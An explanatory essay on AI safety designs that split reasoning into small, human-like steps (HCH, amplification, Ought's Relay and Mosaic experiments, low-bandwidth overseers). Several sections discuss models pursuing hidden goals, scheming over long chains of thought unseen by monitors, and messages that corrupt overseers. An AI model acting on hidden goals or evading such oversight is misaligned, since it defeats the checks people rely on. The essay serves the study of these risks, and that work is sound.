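# What makes a model's reasoning step comparable to a human's in size and kind

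## What a reasoning step is and why designers want it small and human-like

Some proposals for safe AI would build a capable system out of many small pieces of reasoning, each no larger or stranger than what a person could do in a short sitting. The whole system might do the work of a research institute, but each piece would be too small to contain a plan of its own, and people could inspect the pieces one at a time. Much of the idea goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described an idealised version in 2016 and then worked at OpenAI on a way to train such systems. All these designs depend on a comparison between one step of a machine's reasoning and one stretch of a human's.

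Deciding whether a study supports the claim that iron supplements would help a particular reader is a small job. The non-profit Ought (2022) used nearly the same question to illustrate trusting a result because of the process behind it. In its procedure, the reader specifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each paper's participants resemble the reader, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis that pools such trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. A person can make these checks on one paper in ten minutes. They skim the abstract, look up who took part, find the paragraph on randomisation and answer yes, no or only partly. If someone asks why, they can point to the line that decided their answer.

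### Three units that share a name

A language model works on *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which software cuts its text. It can do the same job in two very different ways. One is a single *forward pass*, in which the paper and the question go through the layers of the network once and produce one next token, such as "No". The pass takes a fraction of a second and can draw on the whole paper, far more than the person looked at. It leaves no notes, so nobody can tell from the output whether the answer depended on the missing control group or merely on the tone of the abstract.

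A *model call* is one request and its full answer. The model may write out its reasoning, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), before it answers. Each pass then adds a token to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as input, so the model can use a remark like "the participants had severe anaemia" again several hundred tokens later. One call can contain thousands of passes, and by the end the model may have considered more than the person did in ten minutes. A reader can pick out *visible reasoning segments* in the chain of thought, such as a paragraph on randomisation and another on bias.

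People use "step" to mean a forward pass, a segment or a call. The claim "No step exceeds ten minutes of human thought" could be true of every forward pass in a system, arguable for its segments and false for its calls.

The ambiguity causes problems because theory and design mostly concern different units. Theoretical results about how much thinking fits in a step apply to the forward pass, while the comparison with a person usually applies to the call, which takes in a question and returns an answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested Christiano's training method on a model that gave short answers with no written reasoning, so a call involved little more than a forward pass. In models that reason at length before answering, a call involves far more than one pass.

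A reasoning step can be compared with a person's in size and in kind. *Size* is how much thinking the step contains, which can be measured in human working time, information read or serial computation (operations that must wait for one another). *Kind* is whether the step reaches its result the way a person would. A step can be human-like in one respect but not the other. If a model rejects the iron trial because of a quirk of wording that tends to appear in weak trials, the step is small but not human-like in kind. If it writes forty pages of ordinary checking, the step is human-like in kind but contains well over ten minutes of human work.

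### Hidden goals and the designs meant to exclude them

Training selects a model by its results, but models with different goals can produce the same results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently pursue the wrong target. *Inner misalignment* means that a trained system pursues a goal other than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about models that search through possible plans and judge them against an internal objective, because such a model can act competently in situations that training never covered while pursuing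 the wrong goal. A capable enough model of this type might also behave well during training without having the intended goal.

Christiano started with a system whose parts are all people. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he (writing as paulfchristiano, 2018) asks the reader to imagine Hugh, who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This system is called *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". To answer the iron question, the Hugh at the top might ask one copy to find trials and another to judge whether trial seven was properly randomised. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target for real systems to approximate. Rafael Harth, commenting on the post, observed that it is really a family of targets that differ in which human is copied and how long each copy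 has to think.

*Amplification* and *distillation* are the practical route. In amplification, a person, H, splits a question into subquestions, passes those to copies of a model, X, and combines the answers. In distillation, developers train X to produce directly the answer that H and the copies reached together. The cycle then repeats with the improved X. In her summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra writes that this works only if both halves of the cycle preserve alignment and at least some human experts can keep improving their results by delegating. She is optimistic about amplification because she hopes each copy will still make its individual decisions as a human assistant would, and the design depends on this.

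### The safety argument

One can write the case for small, human-like steps as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A short step leaves little room for planning, and so little room to work towards a hidden goal. (Size.)
2. A step that proceeds as a person would fails in ways that people already know how to look for. (Kind.)
3. Steps pass their results to one another only as text that people can read. (Both. Without readable text between them, two short steps merge into a longer one; and the words have to mean what a human reader takes them to mean.)
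4. So people can check the whole system piece by piece.

The first premise has the most theory behind it. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising a model's running time pushes training towards models that follow ready-made rules rather than search for themselves, and that letting a model save and recall intermediate results has the opposite effect. Ought makes a similar point about limiting hidden computation and neural memory. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite some support from complexity theory, a result about planning in Markov decision processes, the standard model of choosing actions over time under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit with only a short chain of successive operations can solve that problem in general, however many operations it runs in parallel.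 They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

That result supports a narrower claim than "no room for hidden goals". It describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and it does not rule out a small plan. A bad aim also doesn't always need a plan at run time, since training can store a rule like "go to red things" in the weights, and following that rule takes very little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) also concedes that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially as people give AI systems higher-stakes work. A model plausibly can't work out an elaborate scheme within one short forward pass. It could do so over a long model call, where detecting the scheme depends on the readable text.

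For the second premise there is mostly argument. If a model imitated a person exactly, it would have that person's faults and no others. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosts a written exchange in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky grants this and then asks what is left once the imitation is imperfect. A model that is five IQ points duller than its original and otherwise the same would still be fairly safe, he thinks. A model that merely passes for human gives no protection against any fault a human judge cannot detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is out of reach, and looks instead to a smarter overseer with some view into the weaker model's workings. So "human-like" is worth a good deal as a claim about how a step works and very little as a claim about how its output looks. (Cognitive emulation, a later proposal from the company Conjecture, leans heavily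 on this premise.)

The third premise follows partly from how the transformer works, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the early layers only through a token the model has written. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of serial reasoning has to go through the chain of thought at some point, and that people can by default understand what is written there because the model learned its language from human text.

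They acknowledge that this has limits. Some relevant reasoning may never be written down, so the text can look harmless while the objectionable part happens inside the forward passes. Heavy training on results alone can also make the writing less legible as English. And the fact about transformers no longer holds if developers adopt latent reasoning, in which internal vectors replace text between passes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) deliberately counts a chain of thought as an interpretable bottleneck because it originates in natural-language training, even where later training has made it illegible in practice. That is a reasonable rule for classifying architectures before anyone trains them, but a reviewer who has to check the iron study needs text they can follow.

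### From safe steps to a safe system

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, and both parties to the MIRI exchange accept this. Yudkowsky's example is a crowd of agents who each live for one day, start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they must design something using Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they succeed, he argues, they do so by carrying out a larger procedure that none of them understands, and their good intentions have no influence on what that procedure is for. Christiano replies that he never assumed good parts would add up to a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and his plan is to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He grants that well-meaning agents can still end up running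 a search with the wrong goal. The two men disagree about whether hard intellectual work can be split into pieces that the workers understand, and Christiano suggests settling this by experiment on simple tasks.

In the iron example, Ought's procedure relaxes the question and searches again if no study survives the checks. If a controller repeats this loop until some study passes, the system will find support for nearly anything, even if each check is brief, competent and honest. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how the steps fit together, which limits on the size or kind of each step can't supply.

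A second gap lies between the step that designers describe and the step that the model runs. Christiano and colleagues say that distillation discards the decomposition, and that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way from the human who split it up. They regard this as a strength, because solving pieces separately is often much less efficient than treating a problem whole, but it is a serious problem for bounding the size of a step. Suppose the human, H, works for ten minutes and may ask ten questions. The first model imitates H alone, which is one sitting. The second imitates H plus ten calls to the first model, or 11 sittings. The third stands for 111 sittings and the fourth for 1,111, so a single call to the fourth model has to match about 185 hours of human work, even though the human step is still described as ten minutes long.

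Their experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-node graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Training worked, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. The experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions, or what happens to human-like steps under this training.

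Training can also make a step lose its intended function without any distillation. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing system with separate networks for representing the board, predicting what follows a move and choosing moves. The second network looks like a model of the world, but training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so none of them has to keep the meaning its label suggests. Ought expects constant pressure to train systems this way, since tuning a whole system end to end nearly always improves whichever score its developers are tracking. A component labelled "checks for randomisation" may do that when it is first designed but stop doing it after such training.

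Anyone who sets a bound on steps, or judges whether one holds, first has to specify whether a step is a pass, a segment or a call, and then answer six questions about the step as it runs.

- Whose thinking is the standard? A medical statistician and a bright school-leaver will do very different things with the same iron trial.
- How long does that person have? Ten minutes allows a look at the methods section, and a day allows a fresh analysis of the data.
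- What may the step read: the abstract, the whole paper, or everything on the subject? The model also brings along whatever it absorbed in training.
- Which aids are available? A calculator changes little. Permission to make further model calls could change everything.
- How do the developers test size and kind? *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes cheap scores for whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains enough to reach the answer. Both scores concern the text, and the passes underneath need some other test.
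- What enforces the limit once the system is in use, and who would notice if further training carried a step past it?

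## Choosing the reference person and the time budget

Calling a step "human-sized" is vague without a duration, because human thinking varies hugely in how long it takes. In ten minutes, a person can go through a short list of questions about one iron trial, but can't learn what a randomised trial is. Copying a number out of a table takes far less time.

Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist who helped found AI, set out that range in 1990 in a table of the time scales of human action. The table has four bands, each about a thousand times slower than the one before. Anderson (2002) reprints it in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*.

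| Band | Time scales | What happens at that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | parts of neurons, neurons and neural circuits do their work |
| Cognitive | 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds | deliberate acts, simple operations, unit tasks |
| Rational | minutes to hours | whole tasks |
| Social | days to months | longer undertakings |

A *unit task* is a piece of work that a person takes on in one go. Anderson cites a 1983 observation by Newell, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran that people tend to break their work into unit tasks of less than a minute. When someone edits a page, inserting a line is one unit task and correcting a word is another. When a student solves an equation, each rewriting of it is a unit task. People ignore the larger task while working on one of these pieces, and the pieces barely depend on each other. If human thought has a natural unit, it seems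 to last about ten seconds.

Designers of small-step systems have mostly chosen much longer steps. Ought gave people 90 seconds in one series of experiments and ten minutes in another. Accounts of a *high-bandwidth overseer* allow a person between 15 minutes and a day, and the person may read whatever fits in that time. A day is nearly a million times as long as one of Newell's deliberate acts, yet a loosely worded claim about "a human step" could refer to either. In all these designs, a step is one sitting by a person, and its machine counterpart is a whole model call.

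### Who is sitting there

A duration means little unless we specify the person it applies to. The *reference human* is the person to whom a step is compared, with stated skills, time and aids. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, offer a useful guide to what this description must include. What a person does depends on their goal, their situation, what they know, and the fixed machinery of the mind, which they call the *architecture*. The knowledge comes from the wording of the task, what has just happened in it, experience of similar tasks, education, and growing up in a particular society.

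Most of that knowledge took years to acquire, and a ten-minute budget limits only the thinking done on the day. A medical statistician who spots a missing control group in half a minute is drawing on a decade of reading trials. A specification that gives the time budget but not the person's training therefore omits most of what determines the result.

The reference person's practice at working in short turns matters as well as their skill in the subject. Ought found that people needed several attempts to get a feel for it, because doing well meant leaving the problem in better shape for the next person instead of pushing ahead as far as possible. Even an excellent programmer can be bad at this. Ought concluded that it wanted a mostly stable group who could build up expertise together. A competent programmer with ten minutes is therefore a different reference person from one who also has a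 month's practice at handing over work, and who may get a good deal further in the same time.

The reference can also be one person or many. HCH copies one person, Hugh, but a developer who wants a large set of examples will probably collect them from hundreds of contributors. A model trained on all of them may combine the statistician's skill at spotting bias with the physician's knowledge of anaemia in one answer. No contributor could have written that answer in ten minutes, even though each example took ten minutes to write. If the bound is meant to hold for one person, someone has to check the model's answers against what a single person can write in that time.

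### What the minutes buy

A short budget is more practical because each example takes less working time to collect. The toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed tens of thousands of example decompositions. Ten thousand ten-minute sittings take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Ten thousand eight-hour sittings would keep about 45 people busy for a year. A model already trained on a lot of text might need far fewer examples, but collecting them in eight-hour sittings would still take 48 times as long.

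A short sitting helps safety somewhat because it leaves little room for a long plan. Ten minutes is too short to design an elaborate fraud, but it is enough to decide to mislead the next reader. A plan can also grow across sittings if each person leaves a hint in the notes, and the time limit makes that harder only when combined with some check on what the notes contain.

A short time budget increases the total work, because each new person must first understand the problem. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of progress, and each person spends eight minutes reading before contributing. With ten-minute sittings, each person adds two minutes of progress, so the job takes 30 people and five hours in total. With half-hour sittings, three people can finish in a total of under an hour and a half. One person with a full day would need 68 minutes. In general, if the budget is *T* minutes and reading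 takes *r*, the total time is *T*/(*T* − *r*) times the time spent on progress. That factor is modest while *T* is several times *r*, but rises steeply as *T* approaches *r*. If reading takes all of a ten-minute sitting, no number of people can finish the job.

The reading time also tends to grow, because every sitting adds notes. A chain of people can therefore start well and then stall, unless some of them spend their turn tidying the notes for the others.

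### Programming in relay

Ought tested the ten-minute budget on people in an experiment called Relay, which ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper, came up with the idea, and Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the sessions. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player started with only the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which could be checked on the website.

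In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. (An earlier count by Ought gives 98 users and 281 separate attempts, for about 47 hours.)

Pandigital Step Numbers had the longest chain, with 41 players working on it in turn. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code wrongly set the first digit of a number to "False", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Together they spent nearly seven hours on a class of problem that the organisers thought would take one of their players 20 to 90 minutes. Finding a bug like this usually requires knowing both what the program is for and how it works, and ten minutes was too short to learn both from somebody else's notes.

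Other chains went better. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three attempts, each building quickly on the last. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong only at the eighth decimal place, which still counted as a failure. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The same person got furthest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. Players also invented their own aids. They marked passages that later readers could skip, and on one messy problem they spent several turns cleaning up the notes and writing out what to do next.

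The score of four solved problems out of 40 is weaker evidence against ten-minute thinking than it looks. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per problem, but 15 of the problems never drew more than five people, and so got 50 minutes at most. A single person would probably have failed to solve some of those in the same time. Nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone, and the organisers concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on puzzles like these. Ought adds that players varied widely in skill, that some could not have solved the puzzles under any arrangement, and that people found it hard to trust code from strangers. The 41-person chain is better evidence, because it had plenty of total time and failed for a reason closely tied to the ten-minute limit.

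### Questions in a tree

Relay let each player see everything earlier players had left behind. Ought's other system, Mosaic, came closer to HCH. Each person saw one question on a screen called a workspace, and could answer it or break it into subquestions for other people, who saw only their own subquestion. Each workspace had a time budget, which the person could spend or partly pass on to a subquestion. The budget limited the total time spent on the whole tree of work as well as the length of each sitting, while Relay's rule did not limit the total.

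In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Nearly all used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Every session but the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace. A question that one person answers in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, so the overhead was at least sixfold. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

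The tight limit had a side effect that matters for choosing a budget. It did force people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that the rush made the problems harder than they needed to be. A person with 90 seconds on the clock doesn't think the way the same person would in 90 unhurried seconds. They may skip the check they would normally make, or guess. A designer who collects training examples under that kind of pressure gets a hurried human as the reference, with a hurried human's mistakes. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each workspace could take in and send out, which leaves people free to think for as long as they like. (That kind of limit gives a low-bandwidth overseer, a different reference human with its own difficulties.)

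Ought's report called the approach "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and warned that the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty. That seems right. An SAT question takes at most ten minutes, so the experiment tested whether people could split up a task that already fits into one sitting. The more important cases are problems that take an expert weeks.

### Whether many short thinkers can replace a long one

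Christiano hopes that a large enough tree of short sittings can do whatever a long sitting can do. HCH depends on something like this being true. No copy of Hugh thinks for longer than his allotted time, so the copies can solve a problem too hard for one sitting only by dividing the work.

In one sense the hope is correct, because small human actions, repeated often enough, can carry out any program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that records what a person does with a question and repeats it whenever the same situation comes up. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After he worked through two tiny examples by hand, the system could evaluate every other expression on its own.

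But somebody has to write the program first. And the people in such a tree would act as parts of a computer, much like the one-day workers in Yudkowsky's example. If the steps are so small that they no longer mean anything to the people taking them, then people can read every step and still not know what the system is doing. The dispute is about whether short sittings can solve hard problems while each sitting still deals with a question that a person would recognise as part of the job.

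John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that they often can't, because people cannot delegate some cognitive work. A natural candidate is finding out what the parts of a problem are. Someone who can divide a problem cleanly usually understands it already, and reaching that understanding may have taken them months. Asking someone else to divide the problem doesn't help much, since that person also has ten minutes. Relay shows this difficulty on a small scale. Players did well when somebody had already worked out that they needed a fast primality test, and badly when nobody had.

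Anderson's work, which is independent of this dispute, provides some evidence for the other side. He argues that what a student learns over 100 hours breaks down into small units that each take seconds to apply. His group built computer tutors for algebra, geometry and programming on this assumption. A typical course contained about 500 rules, such as what to do first when the goal is to prove two triangles congruent. The group could predict how a student would do on a complex problem, such as writing a function in the language Lisp, by tracking how well the student knew each rule. Anderson acknowledges that other psychologists think learning depends on sudden reorganisations of what a person knows, which would not break down into such small units.

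The tutors suggest that skilled thinking has small parts, but they don't show that different people could supply those parts. A single student knew all 500 rules, had a sense of which one to use next, and could return to the larger task after each ten-second piece. Nobody in Relay or Mosaic was in that position. Anderson's subjects were also learning material that teachers had long ago divided into lessons, whereas much of the effort in research goes into working out how to divide the problem.

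People who are hopeful about short sittings have several replies. Relay was a chain, and a tree can assign far more people to one obstacle. Forty copies could each have checked one line of the pandigital program, and one of them might well have caught the bug, provided that someone could say what each line was supposed to do. Copies of one person would also share habits and trust each other's work, which Relay's strangers did not. And a sixfold overhead matters much less for cheap copies of a model than for paid programmers, although it could compound if every further level of the tree added its own.

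The first two replies somewhat weaken Relay as evidence, but they don't really answer Wentworth, because neither explains where the division of a new problem comes from. The orientation arithmetic suggests a compromise that both sides could accept, which is to allow the long budget at the top of the tree, where someone has to understand the whole problem, and keep the short one for the subquestions further down. This gives up the uniform bound. A reviewer would have to check the few long sittings most closely, because they leave the most room for a plan and mistakes there in dividing the problem would do the most damage.

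### A limit on the person is not a limit on the model

Suppose a developer chooses a ten-minute time budget, collects thousands of sittings from a qualified statistician and trains a model to write what she would have written. The budget limits how long she spends on each sitting, but it doesn't limit the model's computation, which depends on the model's size and how many tokens it writes before it answers. This is true even without the repeated distillation that turns one sitting into hundreds.

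Predicting what a person writes can take far more work than writing it. A teacher who wants a factoring exercise can take a minute to pick two very large prime numbers, multiply them with a computer, and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes she started with, a model that reads the product must factor it, and for large enough primes no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time.

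Milder versions of this occur in ordinary text. Suppose the statistician tends to overlook small samples when she is tired. To predict her verdict on the iron trial, a model may need to register that the sample is small, estimate whether she would notice, and then write the mistaken answer if she would not. She did none of that work herself. The model can also do less work than she did. If it met the same trial many times in training, it may recall the verdict at once and skip the ten minutes of checking that its step is supposed to represent.

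Yudkowsky has made this point against the idea that a language model is a kind of artificial person. He argues that predicting what people write is harder than writing it, so human ability does not limit what training for prediction may produce. He has also argued that words expose only the surface of human thought. A model trained on them must either do without the rest or become capable enough to work it out, and in the second case it no longer thinks the way the person did. His worry in the MIRI exchange was imperfect imitation, but here better imitation makes things worse in one respect, because the last bit of accuracy may require a model of the person.

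How much this matters in practice depends on what the developer records. If the examples contain only the statistician's verdicts, the model has to find its own way of reaching them. If they also contain her running notes, including the checks that led nowhere, it can imitate more of her reasoning, though the notes still leave out most of what she thought.

Christiano largely accepts the gap, since he relies on a smarter overseer rather than on faithful imitation and is content for a distilled model to reach an answer by its own method. In his design, the short budget makes the training examples practical to collect and gives the process a trustworthy starting point, but it does not cap what the model computes. Someone who wants small steps because they leave no room for hidden plans needs a separate cap, in units that apply to the machine: tokens written, forward passes run, or the length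 of the longest chain of computation that nobody can read.

Comparing answers can't establish that a model reasons as a person does, and such comparisons become less informative as the time budget grows. Anderson quotes Newell's argument that the more time a system has, the more its solutions reflect what it knows and the harder it is for observers to find out how it reached them. Given a day, two very different minds with the same knowledge may write the same report on the iron trial. Newell and colleagues advise researchers who want to study the underlying machinery to use very brief tasks, which leave little time for learned methods to obscure it. The machinery then shows in response speed, slips of the tongue and memory errors, among other things. Even Ought's 90-second sittings are long by that standard, so a model can match the reference human's answers in every sitting while reaching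 them in a way no person would.

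## Limiting what a step can read

A time limit also limits how much a person can read. At 250 words a minute, someone with ten minutes can read about 2,500 words, and fewer if they stop to think. A model call has no such limit, since the model can read many reports before it writes a word. Designers who want human-sized steps therefore have to limit the model's reading separately.

William Saunders, who writes on Christiano's approach, distinguished two kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. An overseer is the person whose judgement the model learns to reproduce. A *high-bandwidth overseer* may read as much of the material as fits into one sitting, and may look at the answers to any subquestions. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may see only messages from a finite set. Saunders had mostly pictured Christiano's plan with high-bandwidth overseers, but changed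 his mind after reading Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, which restricts each person's reading far more severely.

### Working with sealed messages

Suppose a low-bandwidth overseer has to decide whether a trial supports the claim that iron would help a certain reader. Her screen shows "Does [1] support [2]?", where [1] stands for the trial report and [2] for the claim. She cannot open either of them, so she might proceed like this:

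1. She asks a copy of herself, "What treatment did [1] test?"
2. The answer comes back as [3], which she doesn't open.
3. She asks another copy, "Is [3] the treatment named in [2]?"
4. The reply is "Yes". That message is on the permitted list, so she can read it and move on to the participants and the control group.

The copies below her work the same way. They break [1] into smaller and smaller parts until a part is short enough to read, and nobody sees a whole page of the report. Christiano calls this kind of procedure *meta-execution*.

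Limiting what a step can read is a security measure. Christiano worries about an *attack*, meaning a sequence of messages that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. Saunders gives blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as examples. Adding more copies doesn't help. If one copy goes wrong by chance on one day in a million, the others can correct it, but an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt every copy that reads it. A corrupted copy can also repeat the argument in its answers and corrupt whoever reads them. Sealed messages stop this spread because a copy can pass along a harmful text without reading it.

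These limits don't protect against every danger. Christiano describes a system that works through two questions, first "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but together they commit the system to pursuing an account of the user's values that may be mistaken. Someone who sees only a few words at a time would struggle to notice this. Saunders concludes that people would have to work out safe ways of splitting tasks before building the system.

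### From 10⁸ questions to 10³⁰

Christiano needs a measure of a question's complexity to decide how much a person may safely read. He imagines inventing questions at random, by any mixture of methods that isn't actively malicious. If a question *Q* turns up with probability µ(*Q*), its complexity is *k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*). With base-2 logarithms, a question that turns up about once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about ten bits. He hopes that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the *foundational* questions, which are too simple to break down. The group could then split any dangerous question into pieces too simple to be dangerous.

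Splitting tends to simplify because many questions share subquestions. "How many people took part in [1]?" could come up in thousands of inquiries about trials, so it is more common than any one of them. Christiano assumes that half of the random draws pick a question and then one of its subquestions. If each question has *N* subquestions, the probability of a subquestion is at least 1/(2*N*) times the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from, as long as that question accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined total. With 16 subquestions the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion must discard about five bits of information about its origin. Christiano is sure this definition of complexity isn't the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

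Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He doesn't know at what number in between attacks would start to appear. The lower number can be tested. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws do, so a small team could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He expects that they would find no attacks, but this is an intuition.

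In bits, 10⁸ possibilities come to about 27 and 10³⁰ to about 100. Saunders treats the two numbers as sizes for the set of permitted messages, which is a slightly different idea. The readings are related, since at most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. But a long question can be common, and a short string of random letters can be very rare. Saunders's conversions show how little a person could read:

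| Form of the message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row is too generous. Fitting ten words into 27 bits leaves under 3 bits per word, enough to choose each word from about six equally likely candidates. A reader might be able to narrow the choices that far deep inside a predictable text, but a short message on its own provides little context for predicting its words. Two to seven words is a better estimate.

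A modern model can read far more. Suppose its context window (the most text it can take in at once) is one million tokens and its vocabulary is 200,000 tokens. Each token can then carry up to 17.6 bits, and the full window up to 17.6 million bits. At that rate, the 27-bit limit allows about one and a half tokens and the 100-bit limit fewer than six. Real text carries less because it is partly predictable. But even at Saunders's low rate, the roughly 750,000 English words that fill such a window contain about two million bits, 20,000 times the amount Christiano considered probably unsafe. A high-bandwidth overseer would need about 50 hours to read those words.

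### Replacing the person with a table

If the set of permitted messages is finite, someone could record what the overseer does with each one. Saunders points out that the resulting lookup table could replace the overseer. Anyone who doubts that repeated lookups in a fixed table could accomplish a task should equally doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. At 30 seconds an entry, about 400 people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in a working year.

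Limiting a step to a small set of possible inputs would help anyone who has to check a bound, because they could test every input. With 10⁸ inputs, a developer could run the trained model on all of them and record every answer in a little over a day, at a thousand calls a second. With 10³⁰ inputs, this would take about 30 trillion years even at a billion calls a second. The test requires that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and keeps no memory between calls. It wouldn't show how the model reached its answers, but a hidden goal could no longer make a single step behave unexpectedly, so any remaining danger would have to come from how the steps combine.

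Christiano would welcome such a table, which he describes as a simple "core" for reasoning. If enough copies of the restricted overseer could together reach any level of capability, then using the table enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He put the chance at about 50% that amplification, if it works well, would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans. It is an open question whether a core small enough to be safe exists.

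### Knowledge that needs the whole text

A fluent French speaker may be able to translate a sentence on sight but not to write out what they know as a set of rules. If nobody sees more than two words of the sentence, most of that knowledge goes unused. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, and accepts that translations would get worse and that the system might eventually know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an *impoverished overseer*, able to respond only to the billion most common queries, and hopes that it could learn to use outside sources such as human experts.

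In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that the same loss would affect the ability to be helpful. (*Corrigibility* here means roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control.) Suppose a reader asks whether iron "would help" and mentions elsewhere in her message that she gets tired on long runs. Someone who sees the whole message knows she is asking about fatigue, but someone who sees only "Does [1] help [2]?" may settle for evidence that iron raises the level of iron in the blood. People with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the restricted overseer would take things too literally without knowing it. Wei Dai doesn't think outside experts solve the problem, because consulting them in large chunks exposes them to attacks and consulting them in small chunks loses the same tacit knowledge.

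Christiano called this a reasonable but not decisive objection. He agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped it would become more competent as it was amplified. The discussion under Wei Dai's post also covers why anyone would use people as "human transistors" instead of writing a program. One answer there is that human responses to small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code. Another is that amplification might make an extremely slow algorithm fast enough to compete. Both are reasons the system could be useful, but neither shows that its steps would still resemble human thinking. Saunders concludes that such an AI would no longer learn to reason from humans. People would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

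Past some point, therefore, every further cut in what a step reads makes it less human in kind. Cutting a step's reading from a library to a single report doesn't make it less human, because people read one report at a time. Cutting it to a few sentences removes context that a statistician would use, and seven words would leave her almost nothing to apply her training to. Cuts this deep leave less room for a hidden goal, but they also weaken the argument that the step will fail in ways people recognise. Someone who claims both advantages for a system should say how much each step reads.

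### Classifying an image from a few pixels

Saunders quotes Christiano's reply to the worry that small inputs destroy abilities like vision. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He takes this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by following the same tree of claims upwards from the pixels.

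The reply works best for categories whose differences people can put into words. Most people can tell apart two acquaintances who look alike, but they may be unable to say how, in which case a debater has no chain of simpler claims to offer. Even where the method succeeds and the tree can recognise a cat, nobody in it does so the way a person normally would.

OpenAI turned the game into an experiment in which debaters see a whole image and choose the few pixels that the judge sees. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an improved version, in which a small neural network judges each image from four of its 36 cells. The judge identified 60.6% of handwritten digits from random cells and 99.2% from ideally chosen ones, the same as a classifier that saw the full images. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 70.2%, compared with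 70.9% for the full-image classifier.

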